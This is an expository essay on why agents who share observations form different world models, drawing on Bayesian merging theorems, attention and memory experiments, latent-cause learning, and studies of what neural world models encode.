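# Why people with the same observations form different world models, and what this means for understanding between people and AI

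## Why shared evidence is expected to produce agreement

A world model is an internal model that an agent uses to explain what it observes and predict what comes next. A doctor has one of the human body, a driver has one of traffic, and researchers use the same term for what some AI systems learn from data. Agents often form different world models from the same observations, whether they are economists reading the same estimates or neighbours reading the same news. This is puzzling because there are good mathematical reasons to expect such differences to fade as evidence comes in.

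The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe the thesis that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements, and argue that it is false. Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, lists it among people's tacit assumptions about intelligence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe a strong version that the statistician Leonard Savage held in 1954. He held that anyone who reasons by the rules of probability and does not give the truth a probability of zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. If so, two people who see the same evidence must eventually agree, however far apart they began.

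### How one observation changes a belief

Suppose a machine either succeeds or fails each time someone runs it. Each outcome is an observation, a piece of data that reaches the agent. The machine has a high and a low setting, and nobody can see which one is on. The setting is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes but that helps explain what people do observe.

Suppose the machine succeeds 80% of the time on high and 40% of the time on low. These figures are likelihoods, meaning the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. An observer also needs a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before the new observation arrives. Say she starts at 0.5 for each setting. She runs the machine once and it succeeds. Bayes' rule gives her new probability, the posterior:

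P(high | success) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The 0.6 on the bottom is the chance of success she predicted beforehand. Her prediction error is the difference between what she observed and what her model predicted. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error was 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Her prediction for the next run rises to 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.4, which is also about 0.67. Philosophers call replacing the prior with the posterior in this way "conditionalization".

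A second observer starts with a probability of only 0.2 on the high setting, and the same success raises it to 0.33. The gap between the two observers grows from 0.30 to 0.33, so one shared observation has moved them slightly further apart. The reason to expect agreement anyway is easier to see in odds. A success multiplies each observer's odds on "high" by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Because both observers' odds change by the same factor, hers always stay four times his. But that difference has little effect on their probabilities once the odds are extreme. After ten successes in a row, her odds are 1,024 to 1 and his are 256 to 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.999 and 0.996.

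### Different priors, same evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this in 1962. Let P and Q be two observers' probabilities over every possible endless sequence of observations. Both observers see the same first n observations and conditionalize on them. Let dₙ be the largest remaining difference between their probabilities for any future event, including events that concern the entire future. The theorem's main condition is that any event with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q. If this holds, dₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability 1 according to Q. For both observers to be sure of this, the condition must hold in both directions, which means they must agree on what is possible but can disagree about everything else. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes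 the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which tracks the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the record so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a fixed positive number. Once it has converged, later observations can't favour one observer's forecasts over the other's, which is possible only if the forecasts have become the same.

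Agreement can take a long time. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic begins as though she had seen one head and eight tails, and the optimist as though he had seen eight heads and one tail, so their first predictions of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses, 386 of them heads, the predictions are 387/609 and 394/609, or 0.635 and 0.647. The two nearly agree about the next toss, but dₙ, which also covers events spread over the whole future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem, Bernstein–von Mises, covers a coin with one fixed bias.) In this example dₙ falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so cutting the disagreement to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many tosses. *Compatible Measures and Merging*, by Ehud Lehrer and Smorodinsky, studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only near-future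 events.

Without the condition on priors, agreement can fail. If one observer is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 75%, neither ever updates, and their predictions for the next toss stay 0.45 apart permanently. Disagreement can also persist when only one observer rules out the truth. Suppose one observer spreads her prior evenly over all possible biases and the other spreads his only over those below one half. If the coin in fact favours heads, no number of heads will bring the second observer to believe in the true bias, and dₙ climbs towards 1.

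### Same priors, different evidence

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen different things. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Let M be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's posterior for the event must be q₁ for every observation she could have made that is consistent with M, because otherwise her posterior would not be common knowledge. The average of her posteriors over those possible observations is the probability of the event given M, so that probability is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Because they started from the same prior, the probability of the event given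 M is the same for both, so q₁ = q₂ even if neither has shown the other any evidence.

| | Blackwell and Dubins | Aumann |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | May differ, but must agree on what is possible | Identical |
| Evidence | The same for both, and growing without end | May differ |
| Opinions of the other person | Play no part | Common knowledge |
| What the two come to agree on | Probabilities of future observations | The probability of one event |

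Both theorems also assume that each person conditionalizes on everything she has learned and treats it as certain. The LessWrong essay *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing* points out that this certainty is a strong idealisation, since real measurements are noisy and people often doubt the models they use to interpret them.

A further condition is that observers agree on which hypothesis the evidence supports and how strongly. In the machine example, both observers took a success as equally strong evidence for the high setting. Without such agreement, shared news can push people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, the first two from one party and the last two from another. One expert gives the candidates chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4 of winning the election, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/12,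 1/4 and 1/6. The first party's chance of winning is therefore 5/12 for one expert and 7/12 for the other. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. After conditionalizing on this news, the first expert lowers the party's chance to 1/3 and the second raises it to 2/3, so the gap between them doubles. They move apart because the first expert thought the party had picked its weaker candidate, while the second thought it had picked the strongest candidate in the race. Neither made an arithmetic error, though whether that makes both of them rational is a separate question.

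### Same predictions, different causes

Blackwell and Dubins's result covers predictions of events that the observers will get to see, but not their beliefs about latent variables. A reader's comment under *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing* gives an example. Charlie keeps tossing a coin and telling Alice and Bob the result, which is always heads. They consider three hypotheses, which are that the coin is fair, that it always lands heads, and that it is fair but Charlie only reports heads. Alice's priors are 40%, 40% and 20%, in that order, and Bob's are 40%, 20% and 40%. Each report halves the likelihood of the first hypothesis and leaves the other two unchanged. Alice's beliefs therefore approach 67% for the coin that always lands heads and 33% for selective reporting, while Bob's approach 33% and 67%.

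The theorem's conditions and conclusion both hold in this case, although the commenter offers it as one where the conditions fail. Alice and Bob both become sure that the next report will be "heads". But they never come to share an explanation, because the two surviving hypotheses give every possible series of reports the same probability. This is called non-identifiability, which means that the available observations fit several models equally well. The likelihood ratio between those models is 1, so updating on the observations doesn't change their prior odds.

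Acemoglu and colleagues show that this problem is not limited to contrived cases, because people who nearly agree on what signals mean can still disagree substantially about what lies behind them. In their main example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch an endless public series of signals, each an "a" or a "b". In the textbook version, both know how often the signal matches the state, say 70% of the time. They will therefore agree that the state is A if 70% of the signals are "a" in the long run, and B if 30% are.

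Loosening this assumption very slightly can prevent agreement. In this example, each person is 99.9% sure that the signal's accuracy lies in a band 0.01 wide, and leaves 0.1% for the possibility that the signals are uninformative. The first person's band is centred on 0.70, and her prior for state A is 1/3. The second person's band is centred on 0.72, and his prior is 2/3. If "a" turns up 70% of the time in the long run, the frequency falls inside the first person's band, where it favours A by about 100,000 to 1, and she becomes all but certain of A. The second person would not expect informative signals to produce that frequency, so he concludes that they are uninformative and stays at 2/3. Had the frequency been 72%, he would have learned the state and she would have stayed at 1/3. At almost any other frequency, both keep their priors. In every case they finish about a third apart or more,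 even though they agree exactly on how often "a" will appear in future. Before the signals start, each is almost certain of learning the true state and almost certain that the other will not.

People treat a surprising frequency as a reason to distrust the signals, and often they should. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there make a strong case for promoting a candidate and five make a stronger one, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal.

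Their general theorem shows that every textbook model of this kind can be loosened, by an arbitrarily small amount, in some way that keeps disagreement above a fixed level. It does not show that every small loosening has this effect. Under an added smoothness assumption, they find that the outcome depends on how fast a person's probability falls off for accuracies far from her best guess (the tails of her beliefs). Agreement is fragile when it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives when it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. They also find that beliefs can stay very close for long stretches in the middle of the process before drifting apart, so agreement at one moment is poor evidence that two people will keep agreeing.

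### When the truth is not among the options

In the textbook version, people never question their assumptions about the signals. Even when the data make those assumptions look absurd, people attribute the mismatch to chance. This is one symptom of a misspecified model, which cannot represent the truth no matter what values its parameters take.

Suppose the machine really succeeds 60% of the time, but the first observer's model still allows only 80% (high) or 40% (low). In a typical ten runs she sees six successes, each doubling her odds on "high", and four failures, each cutting them to a third, so her odds are multiplied by 64/81. After 200 runs at this rate, her probability for "high" has fallen from 50% to less than 1%, and she expects the machine to fail more often than it succeeds, although it keeps doing the opposite. If another observer's model allows 70% or 30%, the same ten runs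 multiply his odds on "high" by about 5.4. As the runs continue, the same data make her certain of "low" and him certain of "high".

Each learner has moved to whichever available option predicts the data less badly. This is the general pattern, and QuantEcon notes for a similar case that belief concentrates on the wrong model closest to the truth. But when such learners' actions affect what they see next, the actions sometimes never converge, as Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

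### What arrives and what gets noticed

In all these results, "the same evidence" means that both people update on the same thing, not just that they receive the same input. Suppose Charlie tosses his coin once a minute and keeps quiet after tails. Alice is watching the clock, and she works out what he is doing from the gaps between his reports. Bob counts the reports but ignores their timing, so he doesn't work it out. Both heard the same reports and silences, but the silences were evidence only for Alice. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) describes this distinction as "observation is not yet inference".

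Inattention is the simplest way for that gap to open, and it is possible to rule it out and still get different world models. Take a machine whose inner workings nobody knows, and let two observers watch ten trials, with S for a success and F for a failure:

**SSSSSFFFFF**

Both observers see all ten trials and would write down the same ten letters, which form their shared record. Three differences between them can still matter. They may have different inferential targets, which are the quantities or questions they are trying to settle from their observations. They may use different state representations, which are the compressed descriptions of the situation that they keep and reason with. They may also have different update priorities, so that the same kind of prediction error leads one of them to revise a great deal and the other hardly at all.

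## Asking different questions of the same evidence

Two observers see the same record of a machine's ten trials, SSSSSFFFFF (five successes, then five failures). The first is thinking of buying the machine and wants to know how often it succeeds, so she comes away with "5 out of 10". The second has to repair it and wants to know whether anything about it changed during the trials, so he comes away with "it worked, and then it stopped". Which parts of a record are worth keeping depends on what the observer wants to infer from it.

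### What a summary can leave out

Her summary loses nothing she needs, as long as the machine has a fixed success rate θ and no trial affects another. Under those assumptions, every record with five successes and five failures has the same probability, θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵, whatever the order. The order therefore carries no information about θ. Statisticians call her count a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to one given target. If O stands for the observations, T for the summary and Y for the target, T is sufficient for Y when

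P(Y | T) = P(Y | O)

Someone who has only the summary then reaches the same belief about Y as someone who has the whole record.

There are 252 ways to order five successes and five failures, and only two of them contain a single switch (all the successes first, or all the failures first). If the first observer keeps only the count and someone later asks her whether the record had just one switch, she can only give a probability of 2/252, or about 0.8%. Her assumptions make every order equally likely, so the one that occurred was no more remarkable to her than SFFSFSSFSF, whereas the second observer considers the order the most important part of the record.

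We can calculate how much he would lose by adopting her summary. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the success rate stayed the same throughout and that it changed exactly once, with the change equally likely to fall in any of the nine gaps between trials. He knows nothing about the rates, so he treats all values as equally likely, and he treats the rates before and after a change as independent. With a fixed rate, this exact record has a probability of 1/2,772. With one change, its probability averages about 1/212, mostly because a change after the fifth trial fits the record so well. The full record therefore favours a change by about 13 to 1, which raises his probability of a change from 50% to 93%. If he had heard only "5 out of 10", the odds would have been 1.4 to 1, and his probability would have risen to 58%.

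The two also disagree about the next trial. If she too began by treating all rates as equally likely, she now gives success a probability of 0.50. He gives it about 0.20, assuming no further change.

He doesn't need the whole record either. "One switch, after the fifth trial" is enough to decide whether the machine changed, because five successes followed by five failures support a change exactly as strongly as five failures followed by five successes. But that summary would be of little use to a third person who only wanted to predict the next trial, because it leaves out whether the machine switched to successes or to failures.

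### The information bottleneck

Short summaries that are exactly sufficient are rare outside textbook cases. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, gives this as the motivation for a looser standard, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed. They look for the summary T that minimises

I(O;T) − β I(T;Y)

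Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the amount of detail the summary retains about the observations, which should be kept small. The second is how much information the summary carries about the target, Y. The number β sets how much extra detail to accept for each bit of information about Y. At β = 0 the best summary treats all observations alike, and it becomes more detailed as β grows. No summary can carry more information about Y than the observations did.

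A small example shows how the answer depends on Y. Suppose each of a lecturer's comments is either aggressive or not and either insightful or not, with all four combinations equally likely. If the target is whether a comment was aggressive, noting that alone uses 1 bit and gives 1 bit about the target, so it scores 1 − β. A full description uses 2 bits but still gives only 1 bit about the target, so it scores 2 − β, which is always worse. Keeping nothing scores 0. So for any β above 1, it is best to record only whether the comment was aggressive. A listener whose target is insight does best to record only whether it was insightful, by the same calculation. Two listeners with the same hearing, memory and β therefore end up with notes that have no information in common.

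Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech. A transcript takes up far less space than the recording and keeps all the words, so it is a good summary for someone who wants to know what the speaker said, but a poor one for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their method works out what to keep for a given Y, here the words or the speaker's identity, but it doesn't determine which Y is the better choice.

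### When the question depends on the answer

In these examples the listeners' notes are incomplete but not misleading, because each listener settled on a question before hearing anything. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has modeled people whose question depends on what they hear, and they end up with false beliefs. These "ideological" Bayesians, as he calls them, always use Bayes' rule to update on something true, but their habits of attention determine which truth they update on.

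In his example, a lecturer like the one above makes comments that are aggressive half the time and insightful half the time, with the two traits independent of each other. The lecturer's critics and fans both know these odds at the start, and both can take in only one fact per comment. Critics notice aggression when it is there, and otherwise consider whether the comment was insightful. Fans notice insight when it is there, and otherwise consider whether the comment was aggressive. The table shows the probability each group then assigns to the comment having been aggressive.

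| Comment | Critics notice | Critics' probability of aggression | Fans notice | Fans' probability of aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, not insightful | Aggressive | 100% | Aggressive | 100% |
| Aggressive, insightful | Aggressive | 100% | Insightful | 50% |
| Not aggressive, insightful | Insightful | 50% | Insightful | 50% |
| Neither | Not insightful | 50% | Not aggressive | 0% |
| Average | | 75% | | 50% |

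After 100 comments, critics estimate that about 75 were aggressive, while fans correctly estimate 50. The estimates reverse for insightful comments, with fans estimating 75 and critics 50. Dorst also finds that a typical critic is over 99% sure that the lecturer is aggressive more than 55% of the time, while a typical fan is only about 10% sure.

The critics' mistake is in the third and fourth rows. They would have noticed any aggression, so noticing none proves there was none, and their estimate should drop to 0%. It stays at 50% because they treat the question they happened to ask as unrelated to the comment.

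This kind of bias requires a correlation between the question critics ask and what is there to see. Critics who always asked about aggression would average 50%, and so would critics who tossed a coin to choose their question. But the correlation need not be perfect. If critics ask about aggression 90% of the time when it is present and half the time when it is absent, they average 60%, which is still enough to make them confident and wrong after many comments. Dorst suspects that almost any correlation would have a similar effect, but he describes this as work in progress.

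He also conjectures, though he says he has no proof, that the split would survive both sides learning about it. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each person always learns the answer to the same fixed question. Dorst expects the split to last because people have little access to their own habits of attention. A critic would have to start asking a different question, about his own reactions, to spot the pattern.

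What the two sides tell each other probably matters a lot. If a fan and a critic compared notes on every comment, they would agree, since each would know whatever the other had noticed. But if they went on ignoring what their silences implied, their shared estimates would still be too high, at about 62 or 63 aggressive comments out of 100 and just as many insightful ones.

### Experienced farmers who had never noticed

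A field experiment in Indonesia gives some idea of how the selective noticing in Dorst's model works in practice. Farmers in the Nusa Penida district tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed 489 of these farmers for *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). The farmers had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average, and nearly all could say how far apart their lines were. But 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess at the best size.

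The researchers explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. A farmer who thinks that pod size probably doesn't matter won't keep track of it. He cuts pods of haphazard sizes, so he is in effect running an experiment every season. But he can't connect the sizes with the yields, so nothing he sees can correct his belief. In the model, the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large even when attention takes very little effort.

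To find out whether pod size mattered, Hanna and colleagues ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one group, they sorted each farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large. They predicted that the typical farmer would raise his income by 7% if he switched from his average size to his best one. In another group, they tried a wider range of sizes, and the predicted gain was 38%. They extrapolated these figures from trial yields and past prices, and did not measure later income. Farmers did have opinions about the spacing between pods, and most were already close to the better of the two distances tested.

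The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they saw all the raw data. In the next survey, their pod sizes had not changed detectably compared with those of a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of results from his own plot, showing which size had earned the most, and talked him through it. About two months later, pods had shrunk in both groups from an average of 106 grams at the start of the study, but by about 7 grams less among the farmers who had received tables.

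That effect is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that adjusts for fixed differences between individual farmers. The evidence that the table did more than the trial alone is stronger, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.015 in the two versions. The table also came with a recommendation, so some farmers may just have been following advice. But only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods on the advice of a government, a charity or a friend.

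The table contained much less information than the trial that produced it, and the farmer had witnessed the events behind every number. But it gave him the answer to a question about pod size that he had not been asking. In the researchers' model, such a table, together with what the farmer already remembers, is a sufficient statistic for his decision about pod size.

### Readers who remembered more than they could recall

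The farmers apparently never took in the sizes of their pods. In other cases, people take in details but then fail to recall them. In *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (1977), Anderson and Pichert gave 39 students a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and spend the day at one boy's house, which has a coin collection and a colour television, but also a leaky roof and a damp basement. Some students read the story as if they were burglars, and others as if they were thinking of buying the house.

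After a twelve-minute vocabulary test, the students wrote down everything they could remember of the story. The researchers scored their recall against a list of the story's 72 ideas. Students recalled more of the ideas that mattered to their role, whether burglar or homebuyer. A few minutes later everyone tried again, after half of them had switched roles. Those who switched recalled an extra 7.1% of the ideas that had just become important, while those who kept their role recalled 2.9% less of the ideas that were still unimportant to them. In a second experiment, all 16 students switched, and they gained 10%.

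The extra details must have been in memory all along, because nobody read the story again. Most of the students interviewed insisted they had written down all they could remember the first time. One who switched from burglar to homebuyer described going through the upstairs rooms in her mind, looking for faults, and then remembering that the basement was damp.

The original question may still have affected what the students stored. When the researchers asked how the role had affected their reading, the students said they had looked out for whatever mattered to it. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, a later paper, treats it as known that a prior perspective can affect both storage and retrieval. The gains were also small. Adopting the other person's question brought back some of what a reader had left out, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much was permanently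 lost.

### Better predictions, worse memory

In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people lose details because they have learned what matters. In their first experiment, 482 people predicted whether a detector would switch on when an object was placed on it. Each object was a black or white cube or cylinder. For most participants, only one feature mattered, such as shape, and they usually worked this out within five trials. After the sixteenth trial, the researchers unexpectedly asked them which object they had just seen.

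Only 45% chose correctly. Another 30% chose the object that had the right shape but the wrong colour (or the reverse, if colour was what mattered). People who had seen only two trials, most of whom hadn't learned the rule, did better. When the last object had set off the detector, they were right 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people who had seen sixteen trials. When it hadn't, the figures were 57% and about 40%. So practice helped people answer the question they had been set, but they remembered less of what they had just seen. Shin and colleagues point out that interference could explain some of this, since people with more practice had more similar trials to confuse with the last one.

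Their second experiment, with 359 people, is harder to explain that way. A cube slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, with a finish line between the second and third. Participants predicted only whether the cube would cross the line. When the researchers then asked exactly where it would stop, people's wrong answers tended to be on the correct side of the line. If the cube stopped at position 2, for example, they were much more likely to answer 1 than 3.

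For another group, the researchers moved the line to between positions 3 and 4. These people saw essentially the same videos, but they mistook position 2 for position 3 more often than for position 1. Moving the line had changed which positions were equivalent for the task, and people's errors changed with it. The researchers had expected people to need more practice before showing the effect, but it was already there after four trials. For cubes that stopped at position 3 after the line had moved, errors leaned the expected way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

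People sometimes formed different models even when they were answering the same question. In the third experiment, 239 people saw only pictures of the cube before and after it moved, and all of them answered the same question about the finish line. For about half of them, the ramp faced backward, yet the cube always ended up on the side it could not have slid to. The researchers then asked this group for predictions about a ramp facing the other way. Of the 119 people in the group, 45 answered as though the ramp itself propelled the cube, 27 as though something unseen pushed it towards the finish line, and 7 as though it would slide downhill as usual. The other 40 fitted none of these patterns. The pictures they had trained on fitted the first two explanations equally well, so this is another case of non-identifiability, and sharing a target did not remove it.

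### Networks trained to predict different things

People who ask different questions usually differ in other ways too, such as in what they already know, but neural networks can be matched much more closely. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation called PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The researchers trained several small networks with the same 4,000 episodes, architecture and amount of computing. The networks differed in which sensor readings they received and which they had to predict.

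All the networks learned to predict their own internal encoding of later moments, and some also had to predict sensor readings. After training, the researchers froze each network and tested whether a linear formula could estimate the object's stiffness from the network's internal state. They scored the estimates by R², where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

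| Sensors the network received | Sensor readings it had to predict | Stiffness readout (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | None | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.43 |
| Camera, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.50 |

The second and fourth networks received the same data, including a full record of touch, but stiffness was readable only in the one that had to predict touch. Even a network that had to predict touch without receiving it as input did far better than one that received touch but didn't have to predict it. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness directly from those sensors scored 0.78, so the information was available.

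Tan and colleagues attribute the result to how the network is trained. When a network minimises squared error, its best prediction is the average outcome given its inputs, so tracking a hidden quantity helps only if that quantity shifts the average. Stiffness hardly affects where an object goes, so it is little use for predicting later images, but it strongly affects the peak force on the finger. When the researchers gradually reduced the weight that training placed on touch errors during contact, the readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then to 0.10, and reached 0.00 when the weight was zero.

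The same thing happened with recordings from a real robot arm. The researchers gave force readings to several networks and tried to recover the current force from each network's internal state. Recovery scored 0.88 for a network trained to predict the force readings and −0.16 for one trained on a target that didn't involve force. An untrained network with random settings scored 0.91, because it passed the force signal through more or less intact. Training on the target without force had therefore made the force harder to recover than before training.

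A low score doesn't prove that a network has discarded a quantity, since the network might hold the information in a form that the formula can't detect. This is less likely for stiffness in the simulation, because more flexible methods of reading the network gave almost the same scores. But drag was hard to read from the main network, even though that network's forecasts of how far a gliding object would travel depended on drag almost exactly as they should have. In another network, drag was easy to read, but the network wrongly forecast that objects under more drag would travel further. Two world models can therefore contain the same readable quantity but use it differently.

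### Whether more data removes the difference

More data sometimes brings people's predictions closer together without resolving the rest of their disagreement. Suppose the machine fails on each of the next 90 trials. The first observer's count becomes 5 out of 100, and she gives the next trial a 6% chance of success. The second observer gives it about 1%. The gap between their predictions has shrunk from 30 percentage points after ten trials to 5. But the first observer would also expect a count of 5 out of 100 from a machine that had always worked 5% of the time, so she still can't tell from her count that this one broke. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't guarantee that she will find out, because she has updated only on the count.

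More data does not always help. The seaweed farmers already had 18 years of harvests, and in Dorst's model more data makes things worse, because each new comment makes the critics surer of a wrong figure. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of more data on the robot recordings by increasing the number of training episodes from 800 to 2,947. They measured how well the force 0.4 seconds ahead could be read from each network. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.47 for the network that had to predict force. It rose from −0.19 to −0.10 for the network that only received force as an input, which is still worse than guessing the average. These networks are small, with about five million parameters in the simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may retain more without being trained to.

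Changing what the networks had to predict had a larger effect than adding data. In the simulation, networks that had only a camera and predicted one step ahead retained little information about the object's speed, because speed barely alters the next image. When they also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead, the readout for speed rose from 0.30 to 0.64 on the same 4,000 episodes.

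## Describing the same situation with different variables

Three observers see the machine's ten trials, SSSSSFFFFF, and estimate how likely trial 11 is to succeed. They all use the add-one estimate, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), which Bayes' rule gives to anyone who starts out treating all success rates as equally likely. But they apply it to different trials, because each represents the machine's state differently.

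| What the observer keeps track of | Trials that bear on trial 11 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One constant success rate | All ten, with five successes | 6/12 = 1/2 |
| The last outcome | The four that followed a failure, with no successes | 1/6 |
| Whether the machine has changed, as it seemed to after trial 5 | The five since the change, with no successes | 1/7 |

The second and third observers almost agree, but their predictions would diverge if trial 11 succeeded. The second would look at the five trials that followed a success, four of which also succeeded, and give trial 12 a 5/7 chance of success. The third would count one success in the six trials since the change and give it a 1/4 chance.

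Both models fit the record much better than a constant rate does, and they fit it about equally well. The record has a probability of 1/300 if the previous outcome matters and about 1/212 if the rate changed once at an unknown point, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 in favour of a change. Which model an observer adopts therefore depends largely on how she forms her states.

### Grouping events under latent causes

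One way to form states is to sort events by what seems to have caused them. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues, 2014) models memory this way. In the model, a person assumes that the world usually changes gradually but sometimes jumps, as the temperature does when she walks indoors. She assigns each observation either to a latent cause she already knows or to a new one. In *The computational nature of memory modification*, the resulting rule is that people revise an old memory when they infer that its cause is active again, and form a new one when no known cause predicts the data well enough.

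The 2014 model deals with measurements that drift over time, but a simplified version works for the machine. After each trial, the observer compares these weights and picks the largest:

- for a known cause, (trials already assigned to it, plus 2 if it was active on the previous trial) × (the probability it gave this outcome)
- for a new cause, α × 1/2

The concentration parameter α sets how readily she creates new causes. The bonus reflects the assumption that causes tend to persist, and its value of 2 is arbitrary. She predicts outcomes using a separate add-one estimate for each cause.

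Both observers assign the five successes to one cause. When the first failure arrives, that cause has a weight of (5 + 2) × 1/7 = 1. An observer with α = 1 gives a new cause a weight of only 0.5, so she assigns the failure to the old one. She assigns the other failures to it too, so it has produced five of each outcome, and she gives success a chance of 1/2. An observer with α = 3 gives a new cause a weight of 1.5, so he creates one and assigns all the failures to it. He then gives success a chance of 1/7 while the new cause stays active. The two observers applied the same rule to the same trials, but because their values of α differed, she inferred one cause and he inferred two.

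Gershman and colleagues tested their model by showing people sequences of lines that changed in length and angle. In some sequences every change was small, while others had a large jump in the middle. The first and last lines differed by about the same amount in both kinds of sequence. People then had to redraw one of the first three lines from memory. Their drawings were less accurate and more like the last line after a gradual sequence than after one with a jump. This makes sense if the jump led people to infer a second cause, which kept the later lines from altering their memory of the earlier ones. Of the four models compared, only the one with several drifting causes reproduced this pattern, but it was no better than a model with one drifting cause at predicting people's guesses about the next line.

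In that experiment, the sequence affected how people grouped what they saw. *Trait anxiety is associated with hidden state inference during aversive reversal learning* (Zika, Wiech and colleagues, 2023) found that people also differ on the same task. On each trial, the 89 participants saw one of three patterns and rated how likely they were to get a painful electric shock. For one pattern, the chance of a shock switched between high and low about every 15 trials. The researchers fitted two models to each person's ratings. One gradually adjusts a single estimate. The other can create separate states, such as a dangerous one and a safe one, and switch between them when outcomes are surprising enough.

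When the chance switched between 90% and 10%, the gradual model fitted 14 of 37 people better and the switching model fitted the other 23. It is less clear how far this difference between people is a stable trait. The same model fitted best in all three versions of the task for 38% of people. Zika and colleagues put the share expected by coincidence at 11%, but with two models and these overall proportions it should be about 27%. Another 32% went from gradual learning when the chances were 60% and 40% to switching when they were 90% and 10%. More anxious people leaned towards switching, but only in the 90/10 version (correlation 0.39). The researchers suggest that the difference between the two strategies may be a matter of degree.

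Two learners can also behave alike for a while despite having different states. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes rats that had learned to expect a shock after a tone. The experimenters then stopped the shocks abruptly for one group and phased them out gradually for another. Both groups showed similarly little fear at the end of this training, but fear later returned only in the first group. On the latent-cause account, the first group assigned the harmless tones to a new cause and kept the old memory intact, while the second group revised the old memory.

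*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies the same reasoning to patients. How quickly a patient's fear falls does not reliably predict relapse, because fear can fall quickly through either route. The paper predicts more relapses among people who readily create new causes and tend to remember emotional events selectively.

### Leaving things out in order to plan

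An agent can also form states by ignoring some differences between situations, which computer scientists call state abstraction. In a strict version, the agent may merge two situations only if they bring the same reward and if, for each action, the chance of ending up in any given merged group is the same from both. A courier can treat "at the bridge, next to a red car" and "at the bridge, next to a blue car" as one state without losing anything, because the colour affects neither her pay nor where each turn takes her.

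People also leave out things that could matter, if keeping them in mind is more trouble than it is worth. The result is a construal, a simplified version of a situation that a person forms in order to plan within it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose the construal c with the highest value of

V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

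Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the world contained only what is in c, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world. The last term is the number of items in c, so each item counts as one unit of effort.

Suppose the quickest way through a maze takes 12 steps, and a construal loses one point for each step taken and one for each obstacle kept in mind. One obstacle stands near the start, and someone who left it out of her plan would need 16 steps. A construal with that obstacle scores −12 − 1 = −13, and one without it scores −16. Adding a second obstacle, in a corner she will never visit, lowers the score from −13 to −14, so she does best to keep only the first in mind. For someone who finds each obstacle five times as hard to keep in mind, including the first one would score −12 − 5 = −17, so he does better to ignore it. The two could see the same maze and want the same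 thing, and still plan with different versions of the maze.

To test the formula, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven fully visible obstacles. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible construals, and the researchers worked out the best plan for each to predict which obstacles people would include. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted chance that people would include the obstacle.

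Relevant obstacles are often close to the route, so people might remember them just because they passed them. Some mazes therefore included obstacles that affected the best route but lay far from it. In one version, 78 people picked which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the formula predicted how often they were right.

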